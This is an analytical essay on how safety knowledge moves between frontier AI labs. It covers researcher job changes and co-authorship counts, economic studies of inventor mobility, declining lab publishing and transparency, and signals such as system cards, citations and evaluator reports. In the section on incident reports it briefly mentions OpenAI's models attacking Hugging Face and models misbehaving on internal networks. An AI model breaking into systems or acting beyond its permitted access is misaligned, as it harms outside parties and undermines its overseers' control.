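Papers take months to write and publish, and authors who move in the meantime may list their new employer. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT shows how much this can distort a count. All 20 authors did the work at OpenAI, but by the time the paper came out, Amanda Askell was at Anthropic and Paul Christiano was at the Alignment Research Center, according to a note on the first page. A program that used current employers would pair Askell with each of the 18 authors still at OpenAI and report 18 links between rival labs, none of which would reflect contact between the two companies.

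Publishing a paper a few weeks later can change its number of author pairs from rival companies. Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2016 agenda paper while at Google Brain and joined OpenAI soon afterwards. If the paper had come out after his move and listed his new employer, Google and OpenAI would have had two authors each, and the number of pairs would have risen from three to four, even though the same people had done the same work.

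Former colleagues may also keep writing together after one of them leaves, as Vlad Mikulik and Rohin Shah did on the chain-of-thought paper. Both had co-written Google DeepMind's report on technical safety, published in April 2025, three months before the chain-of-thought paper listed Mikulik at Anthropic. The bylines don't show exactly when he moved, since he may have finished his part of the report long before April. Labs still run joint experiments, and these can also involve former colleagues. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) has authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but its first two authors, Milad Nasr at OpenAI and Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic, had both worked at Google DeepMind.

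Former colleagues who keep writing together also talk, and each may learn something useful to a new employer. The byline can't show whether the employers wanted this or only tolerated it.

A move can also remove a link from the record. After Jan Leike joined OpenAI, his work with Christiano on InstructGPT no longer counted as cross-lab. Geoffrey Irving had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind before he co-authored the chain-of-thought paper while at the UK AI Security Institute. He probably knew more about how the two labs worked than most of his co-authors, but a count restricted to company employees would exclude him.

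### When hiring is a spillover

Hiring a researcher can be a knowledge spillover even though the new employer pays for what the researcher knows, because the salary goes to the researcher and not to the company that funded the earlier research.

Suppose Ana learns a testing method at Alder that would be worth 10 to its rival Birch. Birch hires her by offering 6 more than Alder paid. Birch gains 4 that it didn't pay for, Ana gains 6, and Alder, which paid for the failed attempts at developing the method, gains nothing. If several labs had bid for Ana, her raise might have approached 10, and Birch would have paid almost the full value of what she knew. The size of the spillover from a move therefore depends on pay, which outsiders rarely know.

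The best-known study of engineers who carried knowledge between firms is Almeida and Kogut's *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (1999). They traced where the patents that cited important semiconductor inventions came from, and found that citations were concentrated near the original invention only in certain regions, above all Silicon Valley. They then followed the holders of major patents from firm to firm and found that these moves influenced how knowledge spread locally. A dense cluster of companies therefore wasn't enough, and engineers' moves between those companies seem to have mattered.

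OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and much of Google DeepMind work within about an hour of each other in California, where the law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. The chip study is therefore a reasonable guide to what to expect of the labs. It is less useful for separating the effects of hiring from those of other contact, since engineers who change jobs locally also keep their local friends.

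Another difficulty is that people choose when to move. If a talented researcher joins a lab that is about to do well, the lab's later success may have little to do with her. *Inventors' Coworker Networks and Innovation* (Di Addario, Feng and Serafinelli, 2025) addresses this problem by using closures of workplaces that employed inventors in Italy's industrial districts. The closures forced people to look for new jobs whether or not any particular firm was about to become more inventive. Researchers at frontier labs mostly leave by choice, and sometimes leave together, as Anthropic's founders did. Anthropic's early success is therefore poor evidence of how much the founders' experience at OpenAI was worth.

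### Ties that outlast a move

Researchers who change employer should bring knowledge to the new one, but some may also flow back through friendships with former colleagues. *Should auld acquaintance be forgot* compares these two ideas in a study of firms that lose staff. The old employer loses if know-how simply leaves with the employee, but it may gain if the move leads the two firms to communicate, because people on both sides can then share what they know. The effect may also depend on who the new employer is. The study cites earlier work on patent attorneys, which suggested that losing someone to a client has different consequences from losing them to a competitor.

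*Gone But Not Forgotten* (Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale, 2003) tests whether inventors' new patents are cited unusually often in cities they have left. The sample is inventors who had patented in one North American city and later patented in another. The study matches each citing patent with a control from the same year and technology class that did not cite the invention. Among patents from 1990, about 5.1 percent of citing patents came from the inventor's old city, compared with 3.4 percent of controls, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. Having once lived in a place thus raised the chance of a citation from there by about 50 percent. The advantage for the inventor's current city was about twice as large in percentage points.

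These results are about cities, and some of the inventors may have moved between two offices of one company, which would make the return flow much less surprising. Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale found in the version they published in 2006 that institutional links accounted for a large part of the effect. But they attributed this to friendships that people had formed at work and kept after leaving, not to company systems for sharing knowledge.

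They also found that the effect was nearly twice as large between technical fields as within them. People in the same field, such as safety researchers at rival labs, meet at conferences and read the same papers, so they depend less on former colleagues to learn about each other's work. A former colleague at Anthropic therefore probably adds less to what a Google DeepMind researcher knows than the 50 percent figure suggests, at least for work that Anthropic publishes.

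Agrawal and colleagues offered a simple model of why such friendships survive. Let $k$ be what a relationship is worth each year while two people work in the same place, $k^{*}$ what it is worth each year after they separate, $m$ the yearly chance of separation and $r$ the interest rate. The value of the relationship is

$$V = \frac{k + \frac{m}{r}\,k^{*}}{r + m}.$$

Suppose a relationship is worth 10 a year to two colleagues and the interest rate is 10 percent. If the relationship becomes worthless once one of them leaves, raising the yearly chance of separation from 10 to 30 percent cuts its present value from 50 to 25. If it would still be worth 8 a year after a move, the same change cuts its present value only from 90 to 85. People who expect to change jobs therefore have good reason to invest in relationships that will survive the change. AI researchers change jobs often, so we should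 expect many friendships across company lines and many joint papers that come from them.

Some knowledge spreads without personal ties. *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Across Time and Space*, by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat, followed 9,483 elite life scientists and looked at work finished before a move to a new institution. Scientists in the old location cited these articles about as often after the move as before. This was not true of citations in patents, which suggests that industrial use of the work depended more on having its author nearby. For AI labs, this fits the idea that a published safety paper reaches every competitor, while the experience needed to make the method work in a product is more likely to move with the researcher.

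### How much of the flow is due to moves

Citation studies, starting with those of Jaffe and colleagues, had shown that knowledge spreads more easily over short distances. *Mobility of skilled workers and coinvention networks* (Breschi and Lissoni, 2009) tested whether distance itself was the reason. It repeated the earlier test on patent applications by US inventors in drugs, biotechnology and organic chemistry, but accounted for inventors who had changed firms and for the co-inventor networks their moves created. The remaining effect of distance was much smaller. Inventors rarely moved far, so their contacts stayed nearby, and much of what had looked like an effect of distance was knowledge passed between people who had worked together. Breschi and Lissoni's earlier paper, *Mobility and Social Networks*, had found that the local effect tended to vanish when no chain of collaborators linked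 the citing and cited patents.

The strongest reason to keep authors who change employer is that removing everyone who had changed firms from the patent data would also remove much of the spillover.

The citation studies disagree about whether to count inventors who cite their own earlier patents after changing company. Breschi and Lissoni's *Mobility of inventors and the geography of knowledge spillovers* includes these citations. Agrawal and colleagues removed them, along with citations within a single company, because they did not regard either kind as a spillover. Together these made up 11.6 percent of their observations at that stage. When Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and continued his work on human feedback, knowledge moved between companies, but he did not learn it from another researcher. A study of how companies learn should count this, provided that OpenAI didn't fully pay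 for the knowledge, while a study of how researchers learn from each other should leave it out.

None of this measures the value of the knowledge that moves. Zacchia (2020), in *Knowledge Spillovers through Networks of Scientists*, estimated that value for publicly traded companies. He linked two companies more strongly when a larger share of their inventors had former patent collaborators at both. He then used the links to weight each company's pool of outside research, like $w_{ij}$ in the pool model, and measured how the pool affected the company's productivity and innovation.

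His main worry was that linked companies might do well at the same time for some other reason, such as a breakthrough that helped them both. To deal with this, he used companies further away in the network. Suppose Alder's inventors have worked with Birch's, and Birch's have worked with those at a third company, Cedar, but Alder's and Cedar's have never worked together. If Cedar spends more on research, Birch may respond by spending more too. If Alder improves after Birch raises its spending for this reason, the improvement probably came through the link with Birch.

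Zacchia calculated that the marginal return to society from research was about 112 percent of the return to the company that paid for it, so when a company gained a dollar from extra research, the companies linked to it gained about 12 cents. His doctoral thesis, which has the same title, put the figure at 24 percent. That figure apparently counts only the gains to others, since a total below 100 percent would mean that spillovers did harm. If so, his published estimate is half the earlier one. Both are much smaller than the gap Mansfield found, which included gains to customers.

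Zacchia's method would be hard to use on frontier labs because, to separate knowledge flows from shared causes, it needs a lab whose researchers are only distantly connected to those at the lab being studied. Almost every frontier lab employs people who used to work with someone at each of the others, so no lab is distant enough.

His thesis also examined what happens when a star inventor moves to another city. The star's co-authors in the new city each produced about 0.1 more patents a year, not counting patents they shared with the star. The output of co-authors in the old city declined, and other inventors in the new city showed no detectable gain. If safety research works similarly, hiring a well-known researcher mostly helps the people who write with her and may not benefit a lab's testing team.

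### How often people move between labs

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of AI careers, but its data end before the period that matters most here. It uses about 535 million employment records from 58 countries to trace moves between firms from 2010 to 2022, and identifies AI jobs by searching titles and descriptions for keywords. The 10 percent of firms with the largest inflows received 55.8 percent of all moves by AI workers in 2010 and 73.0 percent in 2022. In the United States, the most central firms were Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple.

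Despite this concentration, firms at the centre often lost their place. Only 72.6 percent of the most central US firms in one year were still in that group the next, compared with 90.5 percent when centrality was measured using workers outside AI. Li and colleagues also found that a firm which became more central tended to have a higher market value the following year, even when they controlled for how many AI workers it employed. This fits the idea that a firm benefits from where its recruits come from, but good prospects may also attract both investors and recruits.

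The study counts subsidiaries as part of their ultimate parent company, so a researcher who moved from Google Brain to DeepMind would not be recorded as changing employer. It also includes many people who apply AI in banks, shops and factories and are unlikely to write safety papers.

The most widely quoted figures on moves between frontier labs come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm. It reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. The ratio for moves from DeepMind to Anthropic was almost 11 to one. SignalFire uses its career data to help start-ups recruit and did not gather the figures to study knowledge flows. The ratios also don't show how many people moved. Anthropic was smaller than the other two labs and growing fast, so it had fewer people to lose and more jobs to offer.

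Taken at face value, the ratios imply that Anthropic was receiving much more of its rivals' experience than it was giving away. A joint byline can't show this, because it doesn't record which way knowledge moved. This limitation is even clearer in Meta's case. In June 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced 11 recruits to a new AI group, most of them from OpenAI. The chain-of-thought paper a month later had one Meta author, who had no part in that hiring round. Any knowledge Meta gained from OpenAI that summer almost certainly came through its new staff.

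### Nine careers

The table lists nine people who co-authored at least one of the joint papers. Schulman also endorsed one. The last column gives jobs that don't appear in the papers' bylines.

| Researcher | Employer on the joint papers | Other employers |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Google Brain (2016), OpenAI (2017, 2018) | Anthropic, from 2021 |
| Chris Olah | Google Brain (2016) | OpenAI, then Anthropic |
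| John Schulman | OpenAI (2016), Thinking Machines (2025, as an endorser) | Anthropic, 2024 to 2025 |
| Paul Christiano | Berkeley (2016), OpenAI (2017), Alignment Research Center (2023) | A US government AI institute |
| Jan Leike | DeepMind (2017, 2018) | OpenAI from 2021, Anthropic from 2024 |
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI (2018), UK AI Security Institute (2025) | Google Brain before OpenAI, DeepMind after it |
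| Jade Leung | OpenAI (2023) | UK AI Security Institute |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI (2023), AI Futures Project (2025) | None between the two |
| Vlad Mikulik | Anthropic (2025) | Google DeepMind |

In three of these cases the joint paper came before the move. Amodei wrote with Schulman of OpenAI and then joined OpenAI. Leike wrote with OpenAI's staff in 2017 and 2018 and joined OpenAI in 2021. Irving wrote with DeepMind's staff and later moved to DeepMind. In the mobility confound, a move leads to a paper, but here working together may have led to the move, or at least let each side find out whether it liked the other. A joint paper can then be an early sign of the larger transfer of knowledge that happens when the author changes jobs. Nine well-known people are too few to show how common this is, and Amodei may already have accepted his new job when his paper with Schulman came out in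 2016.

Anthropic benefited from collaborations that took place before it existed. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) had six authors, three of whom later worked there (Amodei, Olah and, briefly, Schulman). "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) also had six, including Amodei, Tom Brown and Leike, who all later worked at Anthropic. These collaborations are counted as joint papers for Google, OpenAI and DeepMind, although much of what the researchers learned probably ended up at Anthropic.

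The careers also weaken the distinction between labs and outside organisers. Irving and Leung both went from a lab to the UK AI Security Institute, where the chain-of-thought paper's first author worked. If the institute passes methods from one lab to another, it probably does so partly through its former lab employees. This resembles the Columbia students' finding that authors with several affiliations connect much of the network, although here the connections come from jobs not listed in the bylines.

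### A recount

Analysts can correct for the mobility confound in three steps:

1. Date the work. Give each author the employer for whom they did it, using notes on the paper and employment dates, even if the byline shows a later one.
2. Flag shared past employers. Mark every pair of authors at rival labs who had both worked for the same organisation before the paper came out.
3. Recount. Report the number of pairs from rival labs with and without the flagged ones.

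The table applies these steps to the papers discussed so far. It counts Google Brain and DeepMind as one company when identifying rivals, because Google owned both. When identifying shared past employers, it counts them as separate workplaces until they merged in 2023, because people at one did not necessarily know people at the other.

| Paper | Pairs from rival labs, uncorrected | After dating the work | Without known shared past employers |
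|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 agenda paper | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2017 experiment | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 2018 follow-up | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2022 InstructGPT paper | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 evaluation paper | 32 | 32 | 29 |
| 2025 chain-of-thought paper | 196 | 196 | 185 |
| 2026 paper on automated research | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Assigning authors to the employer they had when they did the work can raise the count of cross-lab pairs as well as lower it. Moving Brown from Google Brain back to OpenAI on the 2017 paper changes the split between the two companies from four and two authors to three each, which raises the number of pairs from eight to nine. The same method lowers the count for the InstructGPT paper, which no longer qualifies as cross-lab.

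The last column shows upper limits because it accounts only for known shared employers. Jack Clark of Anthropic, a co-author of Shevlane and colleagues' 2023 paper, had previously worked at OpenAI, which removes his pairs with Leung and Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI after Clark left, so a rule that required them to have overlapped there would keep that pair. Leung had also worked with Allan Dafoe, the last author, at the Centre for the Governance of AI before Dafoe joined DeepMind. For the 2026 paper, the flagged pair is Clark and Jakub Pachocki, who overlapped at OpenAI.

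In Korbak and colleagues' 2025 paper, the only flagged pairs are those between Mikulik and the 11 Google DeepMind authors. Checking all 24 company authors would probably lower the figure of 185 further. If Mikulik did most of his work on the paper before he changed jobs, step one would also apply, and counting him under Google DeepMind would reduce the starting count from 196 to 189.

On these figures, job changes explain fairly little of the contact recorded in the five main papers. Correcting for them removes 6 percent of the pairs on the 2025 paper and 9 percent on the 2023 one, a smaller correction than the choice between full and fractional counting. But the correction matters more among the people who did most of the work, since it removes one of the three pairs formed by the 2025 paper's senior authors.

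The results for the joint experiments depend on how one defines an employer. If Google Brain and DeepMind count as one past employer, Amodei's time at Google flags his three pairs with DeepMind authors on the 2017 paper, leaving six. On the 2018 paper, both OpenAI authors had worked at Google Brain, so all eight pairs would be removed. This correction would be a mistake, because Amodei and Irving had worked in a different organisation from Leike and his colleagues, and the 2018 paper is some of the best evidence that the two labs worked together. *Knowledge externalities and knowledge creation*, by Favaro, Ninka and Turvani, makes a more useful distinction for patents, separating inventors' working relationships from those that came from formal agreements between firms. For the labs, evidence that both companies had approved and staffed a project should count for more than a match between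 past employers.

The flagged pairs should stay in the data under a separate heading, since they may record the kind of spillover that Breschi and Lissoni found to be important. Automating the procedure would require more precise dates than most databases hold. Li and colleagues dated each move by the year the new job began, which is too coarse for someone like Amodei, who changed labs within weeks of publishing a paper.

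## What can still be observed as labs publish less

Researchers can repeat the count of author pairs only while the labs keep publishing papers. Since about 2023, several labs have published less research or less detail about their models, and some of their staff have complained that permission to publish is harder to get. A fall in joint papers could therefore reflect less cooperation between the labs or just less publishing.

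### What has declined at each lab

Companies' share of AI research papers has fallen. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that, among empirical papers at five AI conferences, the percentage with at least one industry author has dropped notably since peaking between 2018 and 2021. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that the share of industry-funded papers has fallen 14 percent since 2020. Both figures are shares, so they would also fall if companies published as much as before while universities published more.

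Paper counts suggest a real decline in publishing at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues found that its output of generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. Output also fell notably at Microsoft and at three universities with no chatbots to protect (Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington). Some of the drop may therefore come from the database, for instance if it was slow to add new papers, but that would not easily explain why Google DeepMind's drop was the largest.

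The Financial Times reported a more direct cause in April 2025. It cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). A longer extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) mentions a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and says researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing its papers on the transformer today. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the lab also held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A rival could learn from research on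 its own weaknesses, so withholding that research would directly block a knowledge spillover.

Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to attack and defend AI models, gave a similar account under his own name a few weeks earlier. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) explained that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic partly because getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years. He had kept publishing only because he was willing to push papers through regardless of the rules. His field, security, overlaps with safety. DeepMind has continued to change since then. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* relayed a Financial Times report from July 2026 that most of the researchers who wrote the original papers on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had been reassigned within a year.

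OpenAI publishes few formal papers for its size. John Ioannidis of Stanford and colleagues studied 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion, in a preprint not yet peer-reviewed. According to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*, OpenAI received 39.4 percent of all citations to these companies' papers, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more of them. The study counted only papers with a company researcher as first or corresponding author and, as 许 (2026) points out in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, left out blog posts and technical reports. The low figure is therefore better evidence of how rarely OpenAI staff lead formal papers than of how much the company shares.

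The best-documented complaints at OpenAI concern research on AI's effects on society. Miles Brundage, who led a team on preparing for advanced AI, left in 2024, and Fortune (2024) noted that he was not the first person there to have trouble over research they wanted to publish. A year later, four people told Wired that the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's possible harm to the economy (beSpacific, *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*). At least two economic researchers left, including Tom Cunningham, who wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" (eWeek, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*). OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's scope (Briefly, *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging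 Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*). Most of the evidence comes from anonymous sources, and the dispute isn't about technical safety.

Meta has changed the most. It used to let anyone download its Llama models, and its Fundamental AI Research lab, FAIR, published widely. *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* (Huang and Weinberg, 2025) reported that FAIR's papers would have to pass an additional review. It cited two people, although The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* gives the number as six. According to heise online's *FAIR*, Meta wanted the lab's scientists to publish less because other companies could benefit from their results, but a Meta spokesperson denied that the company had prevented anyone from publishing. Former employees told Fortune (2025) that FAIR was "dying a slow death" before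 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025.

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new AI group, as a proprietary product. Meta kept the architecture and code private, according to Quartz (2026), and limited outside developers' access to a private preview for selected partners, which Fortune (2026) described as more closed than rivals' paid models. Mark Zuckerberg said the Muse family would also include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

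There are fewer public signs that Anthropic has cut back on publishing, perhaps because it had less to cut. As Carlini understood its policy, safety work counts as research and gets published, while training the best models and designing products don't count and stay private.

### How much less the labs disclose about their models

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information about their main models, from the sources of training data to the effects of use. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The average in 2023 was 37.

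Transparency probably fell by less than the 18-point drop suggests. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) set stricter criteria for several indicators and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. The 2024 scores were unusually high because companies prepared reports for the index that year and disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025 six companies, including Anthropic, didn't prepare a report, so Wan and colleagues had to gather the information themselves.

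Comparing the same companies in both years removes the effect of the newcomers but not that of the stricter criteria, which may account for some of the decline. Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29, an average of 13.5. Meta accounts for more than half of the combined loss. It published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The other three labs lost an average of a little over 8 points.

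The companies' omissions matter more here than their total score. They disclose least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models. They usually report tests of capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, so a rival can learn that a test exists but not how to run it well.

The papers that companies still publish may be more useful than before. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* reports that since 2018, industry papers at the large conferences have been better than academic papers at documenting the details needed to reproduce a result. A competitor could easily learn more from one well-documented paper than from three vague ones, and a count of papers would not show this.

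### Withholding research and doing less of it

Companies have cut back on publishing science before. *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) examines large corporations from 1980 to 2006 and finds that their scientists published less over time in a range of industries. The value attributable to a firm's scientific research also fell, while the value of its technical knowledge, measured by patents, stayed about the same.

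Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi thought firms were probably doing less science, not just leaving their results unpublished. Science was still useful for invention, but firms invested less in it because they seemed to gain less from doing it themselves.

The frontier labs seem to be different. They have large research staffs, and the complaints from Google DeepMind are about finished work that researchers could not release. Rivals can still learn unpublished results from staff who talk or change jobs, but they have nothing new to learn from a firm that has stopped doing research. The decline in the labs' publications is therefore weaker evidence of shrinking spillovers than the earlier decline was. Meta may partly resemble the older companies, since it cut research jobs as well as tightening its review.

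### Whether safety research has declined too

Safety research seems to have held up better than the rest. Strauss and colleagues classed about 16 percent of the companies' papers on generative AI as safety and reliability research, compared with 12 percent of the universities'. The companies' work on alignment and on testing grew markedly, even as their overall output appeared to fall. But the data end in March 2025, before most of the changes at Meta.

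*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blogger's analysis, covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. A language model classified each item as safety-related or not from its title. After smoothing, the share of safety items rose over time at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell clearly at Anthropic.

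The fall at Anthropic may be due to which sites the analysis covered. It covered the company's main website, but Anthropic publishes much of its safety work on a separate alignment blog, including its findings from the 2025 exercise in which it and OpenAI tested each other's models. An analyst who missed the blog would undercount both Anthropic's safety research and its cooperation with OpenAI.

The three companies' figures also aren't comparable with each other, because OpenAI and Anthropic choose which results deserve a blog post, while Google DeepMind's index lists papers on topics from proteins to chatbots. The analysis counts a short post and a year-long study equally, as its author acknowledges. He adds that safety researchers he knows at Google DeepMind say it has become harder to get resources or permission to publish.

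The labs, then, probably publish at least as much safety research as they did in 2023. It is much less clear that they devote a larger share of their effort to it, because safety's share of a lab's publications will rise if the lab stops publishing capabilities research and changes nothing else.

### Motives for withholding and publishing

Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why a lab might keep safety research to itself. A safety finding may also make a model more capable, so publishing it would help competitors. Foreign governments may also read it. Someone who wants to misuse a model can learn from a paper how the model's safeguards work. Writing a paper also takes time that researchers may prefer to spend on something else.

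These reasons apply more to some topics than others. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability research fairly unproblematic to publish, but think some work on resisting attacks is safer to keep private. Carlini, by contrast, thinks security research should be open by default, because nobody yet knows how to make models safe and no single organisation will work it out alone. They disagree largely about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a published weakness, and the answer probably depends on how quickly developers can fix it.

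Google's experience with the transformer helps explain the commercial motive for publishing less. Google published the design in 2017, and its competitors built their language models on it. Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist quoted by 许, calls this a classic cautionary case because Google patented parts of the technology but was never paid for them. Nur Ahmed, another researcher 许 quotes, says AI companies often gain little from disclosing a technical advance, whereas drug companies can protect published findings with patents.

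Labs may also withhold research to protect their reputations. The reported restrictions on unflattering results at Google DeepMind and on economic research at OpenAI involve findings that might embarrass the company, whether or not a rival could use them.

Labs' motives for publishing safety research are harder to establish. Delaney and colleagues list three corporate incentives for doing it: a good reputation attracts talented staff and customers, regulators may require the work, and some of it makes products more useful. Only some of these are also incentives to publish. A lab can satisfy many rules and improve its product with research that nobody outside the lab reads, but to gain a reputation from its work, it usually has to let people see some of it.

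Recruitment is probably the strongest motive for publishing in full. Carlini chose Anthropic partly because its staff seemed to share his views on publishing, but he admitted that he had received some special treatment and didn't know whether others would get the same assurances. A lab can therefore attract well-known researchers by letting them publish while restricting everyone else.

Reputation may also stop motivating a lab once the lab looks respectable enough. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored in the middle of the transparency index. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an especially low rank but see little reason to aim for a high one.

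### How selection distorts the share of joint papers

These motives determine which joint projects outsiders see. Suppose the labs publish 100 safety papers in one year, five of them joint, and a few years later publish 40, four of them joint. The joint share has doubled from 5 to 10 percent although the number of joint papers has fallen, so an analyst would report growing or shrinking cooperation depending on which measure they used.

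Both could be wrong. Let $J$ be the number of joint projects the labs carry out, $S$ the number that a single lab carries out, and $p_J$ and $p_S$ the fractions of each that they publish. Then

$$\frac{\text{joint papers}}{\text{single-lab papers}} = \frac{J}{S} \times \frac{p_J}{p_S}.$$

In the example, the labs might have carried out 100 projects in each year, five of them joint, and changed only what they published. In the earlier year they published everything. In the later year they published four of the five joint projects (80 percent) and 36 of the other 95 (38 percent).

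The share of joint papers can also fall while collaboration grows. Suppose the number of joint projects rises from five to ten, alongside 90 single-lab projects, but the new ones involve unreleased models. If the labs then publish only one joint project and 39 of the others, the share of joint papers falls from about 5 percent to 2.5 percent.

Stricter review should reduce joint papers more than single-lab papers because two companies have to approve each joint paper. If each lab approves 90 percent of papers and decides independently, 81 percent of joint papers pass both reviews. If each lab's approval rate drops to 60 percent, only 36 percent pass both, so joint papers fall by more than half while single-lab papers fall by a third. In practice the two labs would often object to the same papers, so the gap would be smaller. It would also be smaller if neither lab held up work that its rival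 had already seen.

Stricter review should affect position papers less, since they contain little that either company needs to protect, so we should expect them to make up more of the joint papers that appear. The cases in the earlier sections fit this, with joint experiments in 2017 and 2018 and position papers in 2023, 2025 and 2026. Part of that pattern may be a change in what the labs allow their staff to publish rather than in what they do together. But the cases were chosen for their prominence, and some joint experiments still get published, such as *The Attacker Moves Second* in 2025.

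An analyst can reduce the problem by reporting numbers as well as shares and counting position papers separately from experiments. Papers that a lab writes with a university are a useful comparison, since only one company has to approve them. If their number held steady while joint experiments between labs disappeared, stricter review at each company would be a less complete explanation. Only the labs, or an auditor with access to their records, could supply $J$, the number of joint projects the labs start.

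### System cards

System cards can show that a lab has adopted a rival's test, as OpenAI's results on MakeMeSay did. They are also more closely tied to a lab's products than research papers are, so they can help show whether the lab used what it learned.

But each lab decides what its cards contain and when to publish them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one. In early April, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". Google published a simplified six-page card three weeks after the model's release. According to Fortune (2025), British lawmakers later accused the company of a breach of trust because it had promised at an international summit to report its risk assessments publicly. OpenAI's card for its Deep Research tool was also weeks late.

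Late model cards make it harder to trace influence, because the lab that publishes a test first may not have been the first to use it. Short cards may leave out methods, and then an outsider can't tell whether two labs that report a test with the same name ran it the same way.

A lab might also keep a model for internal use and publish no card. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies' most capable internal models were safe to release, and that the companies were debating whether to keep future models internal. If they did, outsiders would know least about the models from which a rival could learn the most about safety.

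### Incident reports

Other companies can learn lessons from an incident report that the reporting company didn't intend to teach. If Anthropic looked for break-ins by its own models because OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, knowledge passed between rivals without any joint work. The date the search began would be good evidence of whether this happened.

Companies have the most control over whether to disclose incidents that harm only themselves, since nobody outside a lab would notice a model that misbehaved on its internal network. A lab can also describe the damage in detail but say little about the training or setup that caused it, which its competitors would most need to know. A rise in published incidents may mean that labs are sharing more, that their models are behaving worse, or that more of the victims are outsiders.

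### Reports by outside evaluators

Evaluators such as METR work with several labs, so they may be the only outsiders who can see that two labs use the same unpublished method. They could report this without naming the labs, for instance by writing that two of the three labs they examined used a particular check.

Contracts with the labs limit how independent outside evaluators' reports can be. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what these evaluators publish because they worry about trade secrets, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Some of these worries are surely reasonable, since an evaluator may learn how an unreleased model works. But a shared method is also likely to count as a trade secret, so a lab could remove the evidence of a spillover while leaving the safety findings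 intact. Strauss and colleagues describe a similar limit on academic partnerships, which typically require the company's approval before publication.

To interpret a report, readers would need to know who could edit it. An evaluator could publish the terms of its agreement with the lab, or at least state how many passages the lab asked it to remove.

### Citations

Citations record some of the learning that happens through public documents, even when two labs don't work together. They become less reliable when the labs publish less. Suppose Birch publishes 50 papers a year and cites Alder's work in a fifth of them, so Alder receives ten citations. If Birch then publishes only 20 papers but learns from Alder exactly as before, Alder receives four. An analyst should compare the rate per paper, which hasn't changed.

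Companies' papers can become more influential even as their share of the field declines, as *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* finds for industry-funded research. This research also tends to cite recent work and other industry-funded research, so frequent citations between two labs may reflect the habits of the whole industry. The same study suggests that large companies no longer depend as much on the top conferences for attention, so a database limited to conference papers would miss some of what their rivals read.

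One missing record can also change the result. Strauss and colleagues found that their data seemed to lack the main version of OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised their count of 17,709 citations for OpenAI's work by almost three-quarters.

A lab can keep its use of a rival's idea out of the citation record by not citing the rival, or by using the idea in a product and never writing about it. Citations also tend to miss private exchanges, as Roach and Cohen found with patents.

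### Shared test suites

Once a test is public, any lab can use it, so two labs that report scores on the same test have not necessarily been in contact. The evidence of contact is stronger if one lab runs a rival's test before the rival has released it, or copies details that nobody would choose independently. For example, if the scoring key for Alder's private version of a test contains a wrong answer and Birch's key contains the same one, Birch very likely got the test from Alder.

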